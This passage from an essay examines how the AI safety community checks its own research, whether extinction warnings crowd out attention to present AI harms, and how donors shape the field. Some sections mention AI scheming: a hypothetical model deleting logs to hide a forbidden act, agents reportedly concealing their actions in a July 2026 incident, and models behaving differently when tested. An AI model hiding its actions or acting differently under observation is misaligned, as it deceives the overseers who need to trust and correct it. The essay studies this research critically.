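Conference review is also unreliable. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, and so many overworked academics have given the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice. In 2014 the organisers of another, NeurIPS, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. If both committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed about roughly 35%. Peer review is better than chance, but by less than its prestige suggests. It does give each paper a few readers who didn't choose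 it and usually don't work with its authors.

Avoiding it also makes researchers less credible. LessWrong has carried some odd claims, and Krueger wrote that these lead some established academics to think its users are very confident and know very little. That impression makes them less likely to trust a sound result published there. The researcher who complained about the Forum shared this worry and didn't want the 70 summaries to appear only on LessWrong.

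AI companies are much more closed than the Forum. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who comb through papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits face a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Outsiders can't criticize a study that a company never published the way they can criticize a weak post on LessWrong. Since many safety researchers now work at these companies, this secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to checking their work than the Forum's membership rules.

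### The culture around the posts

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors published a study of this community in *First Monday*, the journal that carried the TESCREAL paper. They use the idea of an epistemic culture, the habits and institutions through which a group decides what it knows. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists. A physicist at a large collider needs hundreds of colleagues to interpret one signal, while a biologist can often repeat an experiment alone.

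Ahmed and her co-authors describe how the community makes and spreads knowledge, without trying to test whether its claims are true. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". A summary from CITP, the Princeton technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, lists the four places they examined:

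- web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

Critics describe a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums. The student's friends, career and reading then all come from the same community.

Repetition can make one judgement look like several. Suppose a forecaster predicts AGI within three years. A careers adviser cites the forecast, a new researcher uses it as the premise of a paper, and the judges of an essay prize reward someone for citing the paper. A reader who finds the claim in all four places may think that four people have confirmed it, when three have only repeated it.

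Personal ties strengthen the effect. Alex Altair, a researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is far easier to take on someone he knows than "a random person from the internet". New people keep arriving, and applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs beginners with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But beginners who learn the field from its current members will tend to learn its assumptions too.

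Most sciences have some of these features. Cancer researchers also train, hire and praise each other, but they eventually test their treatments on patients. Forecasts about AGI have had far fewer such tests, so the community's habits matter more.

Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study can't show whether AI ethics researchers, who have their own conferences and professional networks, are any more open. The four sites also aren't equally important to everyone. When the AI Alignment Forum polled 34 early users on what they wanted to read, new theoretical research on alignment scored 4.4 out of 5, while typical AGI forecasting and clever ideas unrelated to alignment each scored 2.2.

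### Rediscovering known methods

Mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internal parts to try to work out how it computes its answers, has attracted many young safety researchers. Some specialists in the older field of natural language processing complain in Transformer that these newcomers "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

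Rediscovery has some value, because two people reaching the same method separately is some evidence for it. But the second person hasn't read the objections that the first one met, and may spend a year running into them. Ford doesn't count rediscoveries, so it is hard to tell whether they are more common in AI safety than in the rest of machine learning, where people also forget old papers.

The boundary between this community and academia is weaker than it was. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that academics had begun to take up mechanistic interpretability because students need advisers, funders need someone to fund and "there is free pizza". Safety researchers disagree about the field's value. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest "misguided" and blames the enthusiasm of grantmakers and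 Anthropic's leaders. Google DeepMind had just cut back some of its mechanistic interpretability work when Ford's article appeared.

### Chimpanzees and scheming models

Groupthink does the most damage when the evidence is ambiguous. Some safety experiments look for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies severe risks from AI, so it would be hard to accuse them of indifference to the danger.

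The chimpanzee Washoe, who had learned some sign language, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She might have been making a new word for swan, or naming the water and then the bird. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Terrace reported that his chimpanzee, Nim, had mostly been imitating or responding to his teachers. Terrace had believed that Nim was making sentences until he studied the videotapes.

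Summerfield and colleagues list three faults in the ape research that they want researchers studying AI scheming to avoid. The ape researchers read too many human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for.

An anecdote about a model's behavior can mislead because it leaves out how often the model does the same thing without the suspected motive. Suppose a model deletes a log file in 6 of 100 runs where doing so would hide a forbidden act, and in 5 of 100 runs where it has nothing to hide. Together, these runs give almost no evidence that the model was hiding anything. A paper that describes only one of the 6 deletions in detail, and quotes the model's written reasoning, would still alarm most readers.

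In a passage quoted by Transformer, Summerfield and colleagues connect these faults to insularity. They say that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers that claim to find such behaviour, and that these authors come from a tight-knit community that has argued AGI could be near. People who are sincerely worried may read too much into a strange transcript, and friends who share the worry are unlikely to talk them out of it.

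Safety researchers can answer that the two kinds of mistake differ greatly in how much harm they do. Wrongly believing that a chimpanzee can talk does little harm, while a company that fails to notice a scheming model may lose control of it. This is a good reason to look hard for scheming and to take precautions before the evidence is conclusive, but it doesn't justify overstating the evidence.

In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing, though nobody had designed the test to make them do so. This makes it harder to dismiss covert behaviour as a product of contrived experiments. But one incident can't show how often models behave this way, or whether "scheming" is the right word for agents that were trying to get a better score.

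### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers keep to their own field. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard irrelevant results. They scored each of the 6,442 remaining papers by the safety share of its matching terms, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75. They scored authors from their papers in the same way, and linked any two who had written a paper together.

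Overall homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same field, was 83.1%. It was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher because a link between the fields counts once in the total but counts against each field separately. The three percentages imply that about 47 of every 100 links join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. If the same people had paired off at random, about 51 of every 100 links would have stayed within a field, so chance does not explain the separation.

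However, those numbers don't count the roughly half of authors who had used both vocabularies as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left these authors out of this measure or to have put each of them on one side. Either choice probably makes the fields look further apart than they are.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that the links between the fields are fragile is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths from one field to the other, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same people. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore comes from the shape of the network rather than from a split between safety and ethics. The number of steps between people is better evidence of separation. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are within five steps of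 each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

The study measures co-authorship, so it can't measure who reads whom. Roytburg and Miller considered using citations but thought them too noisy. A safety researcher who cited fairness research in every paper but never wrote with fairness researchers would look completely isolated from them. Roytburg and Miller accept that their results measure social separation and don't prove that ideas fail to spread between the groups.

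The study's conference papers include 2,874 that used only safety terms and 2,959 that used only ethics terms, so much safety research does go through academic review. Some of the safety papers may be by researchers who have never visited the Alignment Forum, because the safety terms include phrases as broad as "autonomous systems". The study is therefore better evidence about the two academic fields than about the community that Ahmed and Ford describe.

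Academic researchers can be narrow in other ways. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics, about 71% of them in academia. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value research on human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines. The survey recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so it may understate these tendencies.

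Bo and colleagues illustrate this problem with the example of explainable AI, a field that builds tools to show why a system gave a particular answer. Its researchers assumed such explanations would help people use AI well. Later experiments found that explanations can make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions. Another computer scientist reviewing the code would probably not have noticed this, because the mistaken assumption was about how people respond to explanations.

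### Paid reviewers and a code of conduct

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to supply the missing scrutiny. The first is the planned Alignment journal, described in *An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026), which is intended for theoretical and conceptual work. Much of this work deserves closer checking than a blog post gets but doesn't suit machine-learning conferences, which favor better scores on standard tests.

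The Alignment journal would pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review and adds $100 for each week saved. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. One reviewer would also write a public summary of each accepted paper, including its weaknesses and caveats, so readers would learn more than that it had passed review. The founders want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and would let any researcher volunteer to review.

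Paying reviewers is a sensible way to deal with obscure posts, because it guarantees that somebody reads them closely. But the founders worry that payment may look like one more way for researchers to pocket philanthropic funds, and that editors may favour reviewers they know.

They may also find it hard to drop old habits of speech. One commenter told MacKinlay and Riedel that their announcement seemed to address LessWrong readers, citing phrases such as "credibly status-accruing". One organiser replied that they hadn't been aiming at LessWrong and just tended to talk that way.

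The other proposal is a code of eight principles for safety research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that ordinary AI research rewards good average performance, while safety depends on the worst cases. If a system behaves well in 99.9% of tests, a safety researcher should focus on the other 0.1%. The code therefore calls for independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. It has four levels of disclosure, so researchers can let others check their work without publishing dangerous details or trade secrets. Navaie stresses that following the code wouldn't certify any system as safe.

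To see how current research measures up, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five good practices.

| Practice | Papers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Meets the standard for transparency and disclosure | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 |

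The absence of replications in the ten papers is limited evidence against the community. Navaie coded all ten alone, and finding none is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. A new paper can also hardly cite a replication of itself, because other people can't repeat a study before they have seen it. Searching for later replications of papers that are a few years old, and doing the same for ordinary machine-learning papers, would be more informative. Navaie is now coding a sample of at least 30 papers with a second person. Nine of the ten papers did express doubt, which doesn't fit the picture of a community that never admits it.

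Both proposals depend on people choosing to do extra work. A laboratory that adopts the code on its own will publish more slowly than its rivals, as Navaie recognises, so researchers may wait for each other to go first. Funders and journals could change that by requiring everyone to follow the code.

### Comparing replication rates

None of this evidence shows whether research on the Alignment Forum is less reliable than research presented at conferences. Someone could test this by choosing experimental claims at random from each, on similar topics and from the same years, and paying independent teams to repeat the experiments.

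The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose 75% of the conference results held up and 60% of the Forum's did. With 100 claims from each, that gap would be about 2.3 standard errors, which chance would produce only about one time in fifty. With 30 from each, it would be about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be luck. The researchers should also compare popular posts with obscure ones, since open comment probably fails on the obscure ones. Work that appeared both on the Forum and at a conference would need its own category.

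Many Forum posts contain arguments or proofs instead of experiments, so nobody can check them by replication. Outside mathematicians and philosophers could review a random, anonymized selection. If they found many serious errors that commenters had missed, critics would have good evidence that the community can't check its own work. Finding few would give critics much less reason to distrust the posts' conclusions, though they could still object to who chooses the research questions.

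The new journal doesn't plan to publish replications of experiments at first. A member of its team thought replications matter less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, although the editors could decide otherwise. But repeating a machine learning experiment often means rerunning someone's code, which is usually far cheaper than repeating a drug trial.

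## Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Gebru, Bender and Hanna also make this distraction argument, which holds that attention and money given to extinction risk come at the expense of people AI already harms. For a long time both sides mostly asserted or denied it without looking for evidence.

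"Distraction" can mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence.

| What warnings of extinction might reduce | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear the warnings care less about present harms than similar people who don't |
| News coverage | Outlets publish fewer stories about present harms than they otherwise would |
| Research money | Funders reject work on present harms in favour of work on extinction |
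| Researchers' careers | People who would have studied discrimination study loss of control instead |
| Lawmakers' time | A bill, hearing or summit session on present harms gives way to one on catastrophe |

Public concern is the easiest of the five to study because researchers can show warnings to some people and not to others. They can't run that experiment on a parliament, so the evidence on the other four is weaker.

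### Fixed and growing totals

The argument assumes, though critics rarely say so, that the concern, coverage, money, talent and legislative time available for AI are fixed, so that one cause can gain only what another loses. Blake Richards and three co-authors came closest to defending this assumption in a 2023 article for the magazine *Noema*. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a whole society can become preoccupied with one danger. But they worried mainly that AI would draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, not from other harms caused by AI.

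Even if public attention is limited, extinction can get more of it without discrimination getting less. The extra attention could come from unrelated topics such as football, or the total could grow. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month about the dangers of AI, 10 of them about extinction and the rest about present harms. After a scare it runs 300, of which 60 are about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 90% to 80%, but their number has risen from 90 to 240. A critic of the warnings could cite the fall in share and a defender the rise in number, but neither would show what the warnings caused, since a new chatbot might have prompted all the extra stories.

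The rival premise is that alarm about one danger from AI raises concern about the others. A parent who reads that AI companies can't control their own models may start to wonder about the software that grades her son's exams. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, takes this view and concludes that people should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. That is too sweeping, because whether one concern crowds out another depends on the resource they share. A committee with two hours for testimony has to leave some concerns out, while a newspaper's website can add another article.

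In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument that warnings of extinction crowd out present harms. On their reconstruction, it claims that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

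Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction multiplied. Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT explains both. They also point out that powerful industries have usually played down the risks of their products, as tobacco companies did, and that executives can get meetings with ministers without warning of extinction.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing toxic material from training data may reduce bias but do nothing to prevent loss of control. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter. Their reconstruction of the argument barely covers research careers, where the case for distraction may be stronger.

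### Headlines and public concern

The best experimental evidence comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025). Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

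One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items, all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

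Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

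| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of the extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

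A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If no headline affected anyone, three or four of that many tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, but only one of the six is statistically convincing. That one uses the capability question, which Hoes and Gilardi came to distrust because it seemed to mix likelihood with impact. So the experiments only weakly support the idea that fear of extinction increases concern about other harms.

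The one negative estimate deserves more attention than the article's title suggests. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold after adjustment. The third study didn't reproduce it. Judging from the published figures, the third study's margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as the second study found. The gap between the two studies is larger than chance would usually produce. It may be related to the British participants, or to the way people rated the statements, since those in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind while those in the third rated them all.

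Using ratings is also a problem, because someone who rates both dangers nine out of ten still can't spend the same free evening or the same $50 on both. A stricter test would make people divide a fixed sum between two charities, or choose which of two bills Congress should debate first. Participants also saw the headlines once and answered straight away, so the results don't show what months of alarming news would do.

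Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones, which is a more careful claim than the title of her paper. The experiments support this claim and make it seem unlikely that one frightening article stops people caring about bias or job losses. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause those harms than extinction.

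Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public involvement in AI governance, argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. If they are right, warnings of extinction have held too little of most people's attention to crowd out much else, and safety campaigners have a practical reason to also talk about present harms.

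### What the news covers

Newspapers have not neglected present harms either. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI that national outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described at least one negative impact, and sorted the impacts into categories. One article could fall into several categories.

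| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs, deception and elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including overreliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. This is evidence against the idea that extinction dominates the news, though a front-page story about extinction counts the same as a paragraph about privacy on an inside page.

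The environment gets much less coverage, with about a quarter as many articles as extinction. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones did (9.1% against 6.8%) and the environment less often (0.7% against 2.4%). Politics is a simpler explanation for this pattern than one topic displacing the other, since right-leaning outlets tend to show less interest in environmental damage of any kind.

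The figures are rough. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, because of paywalls and dead links, and when they checked a sample of 1,060 impacts, the model had put 14.6% into plainly wrong categories. More importantly, they pooled almost three years of news. A test for crowding out would have to compare coverage of discrimination before and after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023, and allow for the growth in all news about AI. It would also help to make this comparison country by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of every type of risk except privacy and security varied significantly between countries, so a global average could hide a country where extinction warnings displaced coverage of other risks.

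### Grunewald's early test

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald posted a before-and-after comparison on the EA Forum that used other measures. He works in AI governance and disclosed that he is closer to the safety camp than to its critics. He complained that people on both sides had confidently asserted their view without looking for evidence, and then examined five kinds of evidence himself.

He first cited President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the testing of powerful models. Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and other present harms in the months after the warnings.

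He then found that Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias were higher after the spring of 2023 than before, but so were searches for AI generally. He therefore used a statistical model to estimate the effect of interest in existential risk, controlling for interest in AI as a whole. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary, searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations, searches for Joy Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, rose by 0.3, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3.

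Grunewald treated copyright as the only possible exception among present harms, but his table also shows a small fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that excludes zero. He admitted that the model was surely wrong in some respects, because other events could have affected both kinds of search. For example, a row between a famous critic and a famous doomer would lead people to look up both.

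The same problem affects his third measure, Twitter followers. Several AI ethics advocates, including Bender, gained followers faster during or just after the wave of warnings, when they were often in the news because journalists wanted someone to disagree with the warnings. This coverage brought them attention, but an expert who spends an interview explaining why AI won't cause extinction has less time to discuss present harms such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams.

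His funding figures are more direct evidence. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, raising the annual amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding. But foundations can take a year or more to change their priorities, so 2023 was too early to detect a slow decline.

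Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism, though he doubted that it helps his side. People sometimes claim that nobody complains that climate change distracts from bird deaths or dirty air. But few environmentalists dismiss climate change, so few have reason to complain about it, and it may still have drawn attention away from air pollution.

He concluded that concern about existential risk had probably not diverted attention or resources from present harms so far. Swoboda and colleagues cite his findings repeatedly, so their paper and his post shouldn't count as independent tests.

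Grunewald also came to think that the whole dispute was unimportant, because a tiny risk of extinction would deserve no attention and everyone would make a risk above 10% in the next few decades a priority. This argument works well at the extremes but is little help to someone who thinks the risk is 1%, also cares about false arrests, and has to decide which of two researchers to hire.

### Money and careers

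Whether funding for AI safety reduces funding for AI ethics depends on the funder. A donor who supports AI safety because of effective altruism would probably otherwise have given the money to malaria nets or animal welfare, not to an AI ethics group such as DAIR. But if a government research council has a fixed budget for "responsible AI", a grant to one field may leave less for the other. Grunewald looked only at private foundations that already supported AI ethics, where one would least expect the field to lose funding.

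Crowding out is more plausible for careers, because a doctoral student can write only one thesis. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics complain that the safety camp has been better at recruiting college students and at placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. Roytburg and Miller counted authors at twelve conferences and found that 9,634 had used only safety vocabulary and 7,264 only ethics vocabulary. These counts measure the size of each group, but not what its members would otherwise have worked on.

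Whether safety programmes draw people away from AI ethics depends on what their students would have done otherwise. Suppose 100 students join one. If 95 would have become ordinary software engineers and the other five would have worked in AI ethics, then AI ethics has lost five people and 95 more people worry about AI. If 60 would have studied fairness or labour, the critics are right that the programme takes people from work on present harms. A programme could find out fairly easily by asking applicants what they will do if rejected, and then checking what the rejected ones did.

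### Lawmakers and the agenda

The critics' best reply to the opinion surveys is that they study the public, not the few officials who choose the sessions at a summit and decide which experts a new agency hires. Those officials listen to a small number of advisers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The same overview accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result about individuals but says it leaves open how the warnings affect institutions, funding and regulators' attention.

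The best evidence for this reply comes from the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality together. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers had said beforehand that they didn't mean to play down bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. It makes sense for an international meeting to concentrate on dangers that cross borders, but if the other bodies did nothing, the people affected by bias and misinformation simply lost their place on the agenda.

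Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute that month. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is the clearest case of a public body formally setting aside a present harm to concentrate on severe risks. The example is imperfect because the institute also took on work against fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms too, and the government had its own political reasons for the change. Still, the change left an institute created out of concern about catastrophe with no mandate to study discrimination, and a poll of the public would not have detected that.

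Legislation in the United States supports the critics less. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, partly because it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might do as much damage. If warnings of extinction had distracted him from present harms, he would presumably have done the reverse. Critics can still say that legislators spent months on a bill that failed, though nobody has measured what they would otherwise have done with the time.

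Both causes have mostly lost at the federal level. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, ending both its provisions on bias and its safety tests. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes the change as a shift from reducing risk to economic competitiveness, and counts no binding federal AI law as of early 2026. Congress did, however, address one present harm in 2025 by passing the Take It Down Act against intimate images, including deepfakes, published without consent. Warnings of extinction are hard to blame for the failure of other bills on present harms, because the bills about catastrophe failed as well.

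Existential risk now appears in official texts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which companies must assess and reduce. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control. Neither example is evidence that existential risk has displaced other concerns.

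Researchers could check for crowding out by counting documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) sorts American federal documents by the risks they cover, with separate categories for discrimination, toxic content and loss of human agency. Repeating the count every year would show whether documents about discrimination became rarer as those about loss of control became more common. Researchers would have to account for changes of president, which probably affect the counts more than anything posted on the Alignment Forum.

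### Proposals to join the two fields

If the two fields do compete for some resources, working together might reduce the waste. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways in which the fields can deal with each other:

- **Radical confrontation:** each side tries to discredit the other.
- **Disengagement:** researchers avoid the dispute and get on with technical work.
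- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** both sides attend the same conference but speak on separate panels.
- **Critical bridging:** they state exactly where they disagree and work together where they can.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last, and distinguish three things that people might want to bridge: communities, worldviews and problems. Communities could be bridged through, for example, joint doctoral programmes or the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a recent body that brings both fields together. Bridging worldviews would mean reconciling a utilitarian concern for everyone who may ever live with an egalitarian concern for those who are worst off now. Bridging problems means working on a shared technical question, which researchers can do without belonging to the same community or holding the same worldview. They concentrate on problems, partly because the other two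 would need sociological research that nobody has done.

To find problems the two fields share, researchers collected 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers published up to July 2025, and one of them labelled each paper by the risks and remedies in its title and abstract. Both fields study models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and secrecy about training data. Both also try to work out what people value and get AI systems to respect it. But ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system, which safety researchers almost never do. Of the two groups, only safety researchers monitor models' written reasoning.

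The language of the two sets of papers has also become more similar over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of this may come from researchers writing with the same AI tools. Their collection leaves out blog posts, and therefore most of what appears only on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where they might have found less agreement.

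### One shared problem

Both fields study distribution shift, for example, which occurs when the data a system processes in use differs from its training data.

A program that detects a disease from scans might be trained on data in which 90% of patients come from group A and 10% from group B. If it is right 95% of the time for A and 80% for B, its overall accuracy for that mix of patients is 93.5%. At a hospital where half the patients belong to each group, the same program's accuracy would fall to 87.5%.

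A safety researcher would notice that performance dropped by six points in a new setting. An ethics researcher would notice that patients in group B had always faced four times as many errors, which the average had hidden. Both need to measure accuracy for each group, and the same repair could help both. If the developers collect more scans from group B and retrain the program, it might reach 94% for A and 92% for B. Accuracy would then be 93.8% at the first hospital and 93% at the second, nearly eliminating the drop and removing most of the inequality.

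The cooperation has limits even here. Safety researchers also worry about a model that recognises when someone is testing it and behaves differently afterwards. That is a kind of distribution shift too, but measuring accuracy by group wouldn't reveal it. Ethics researchers would go on to ask whether a patient can challenge a wrong diagnosis and whether the hospital bought the program to employ fewer doctors, and collecting more scans wouldn't answer either question.

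### Why some critics refuse

Some critics think that working with the safety community would do harm. Bender and Hanna regard its central fear as hype, and Gebru and Torres trace its goals to eugenics. On either view, a joint project would make bad ideas respectable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that compromise can turn into "ethics- or safety-washing", in which a company advertises a collaboration but changes nothing important, and that they may underestimate the value of confrontation.

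Unequal resources are another reason for reluctance. If one partner pays for the computing power and most of the salaries, it will probably choose the problem, and it will tend to choose one that engineers can solve, because those are the easiest to share. Interviews with benefit claimants or data workers may then be dropped. Roytburg and Miller, who want shared research programmes and venues, write that some engineers, for their part, find calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" too vague to build into a system. According to Bristow and colleagues, some safety researchers compare fixing bias to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

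Sometimes the two sides also want incompatible things. A joint project could make face-matching software much more accurate for Black people, which might have prevented Robert Williams's arrest. But someone who wants the police to stop using such software would see that improvement as a defeat, because it removes one of the strongest arguments for a ban and lets the police search more faces with more confidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave such conflicts out of their study and list how to resolve them as an open question.

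## Whether donors set the agenda for research and policy

Critics think that a few donors decide what AI safety researchers study, because those donors provide most of the field's independent funding. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### Influence without orders

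A donor can change what a field believes by choosing whom to fund. Suppose 100 equally good researchers apply for grants, and half of them think advanced AI is very dangerous. If the donor funds 15 of the worried researchers and five of the others, three-quarters of the funded group will be worried, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of the field would then find broad agreement, partly because of the donor's choices. To detect this effect, someone would need the funders' records to compare successful and rejected proposals of similar quality and check whether the applicants' opinions predicted the result.

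Donors can also lead applicants to adapt their plans. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a Coefficient Giving programme on AI and global health worth $10 million to $30 million, and stressed that the money wasn't for building AI tools for particular health problems. Someone who wanted to build a tool that detects tuberculosis on X-rays could ignore the call or propose to study how poor countries should regulate such tools. Every funder has to define what it will pay for, so one call is weak evidence that donors change applicants' plans. Early drafts of proposals, or a comparison of what people worked on before and after a call appeared, would be better evidence. The fear of offending funders that Cremer described could also lead people to change their plans, even without a call.

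Funding also affects who stays in the field. A researcher whose grant application fails may take a job at a bank, and the field then loses that person's opinions as well as their work. Measuring this effect would require following rejected applicants for several years.

The collapse of FTX was close to a natural experiment in how donors affect research. According to a history of the field posted on LessWrong in 2026, FTX's Future Fund gave $18.7 million in named AI safety grants between February and August 2022. The money stopped that November for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research, and some recipients had to give theirs back. If the groups that lost FTX money closed more often than similar groups, or moved towards topics that Open Philanthropy preferred, that would be good evidence that donors shape the field.

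Redwood Research survived the collapse of FTX, which had given it $6.6 million in July 2022. Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million that year, so FTX supplied 38% of the two donors' combined funding. But a well-connected group with a second large donor would be expected to survive, so Redwood's survival is weak evidence about small groups.

### How Coefficient Giving describes its work

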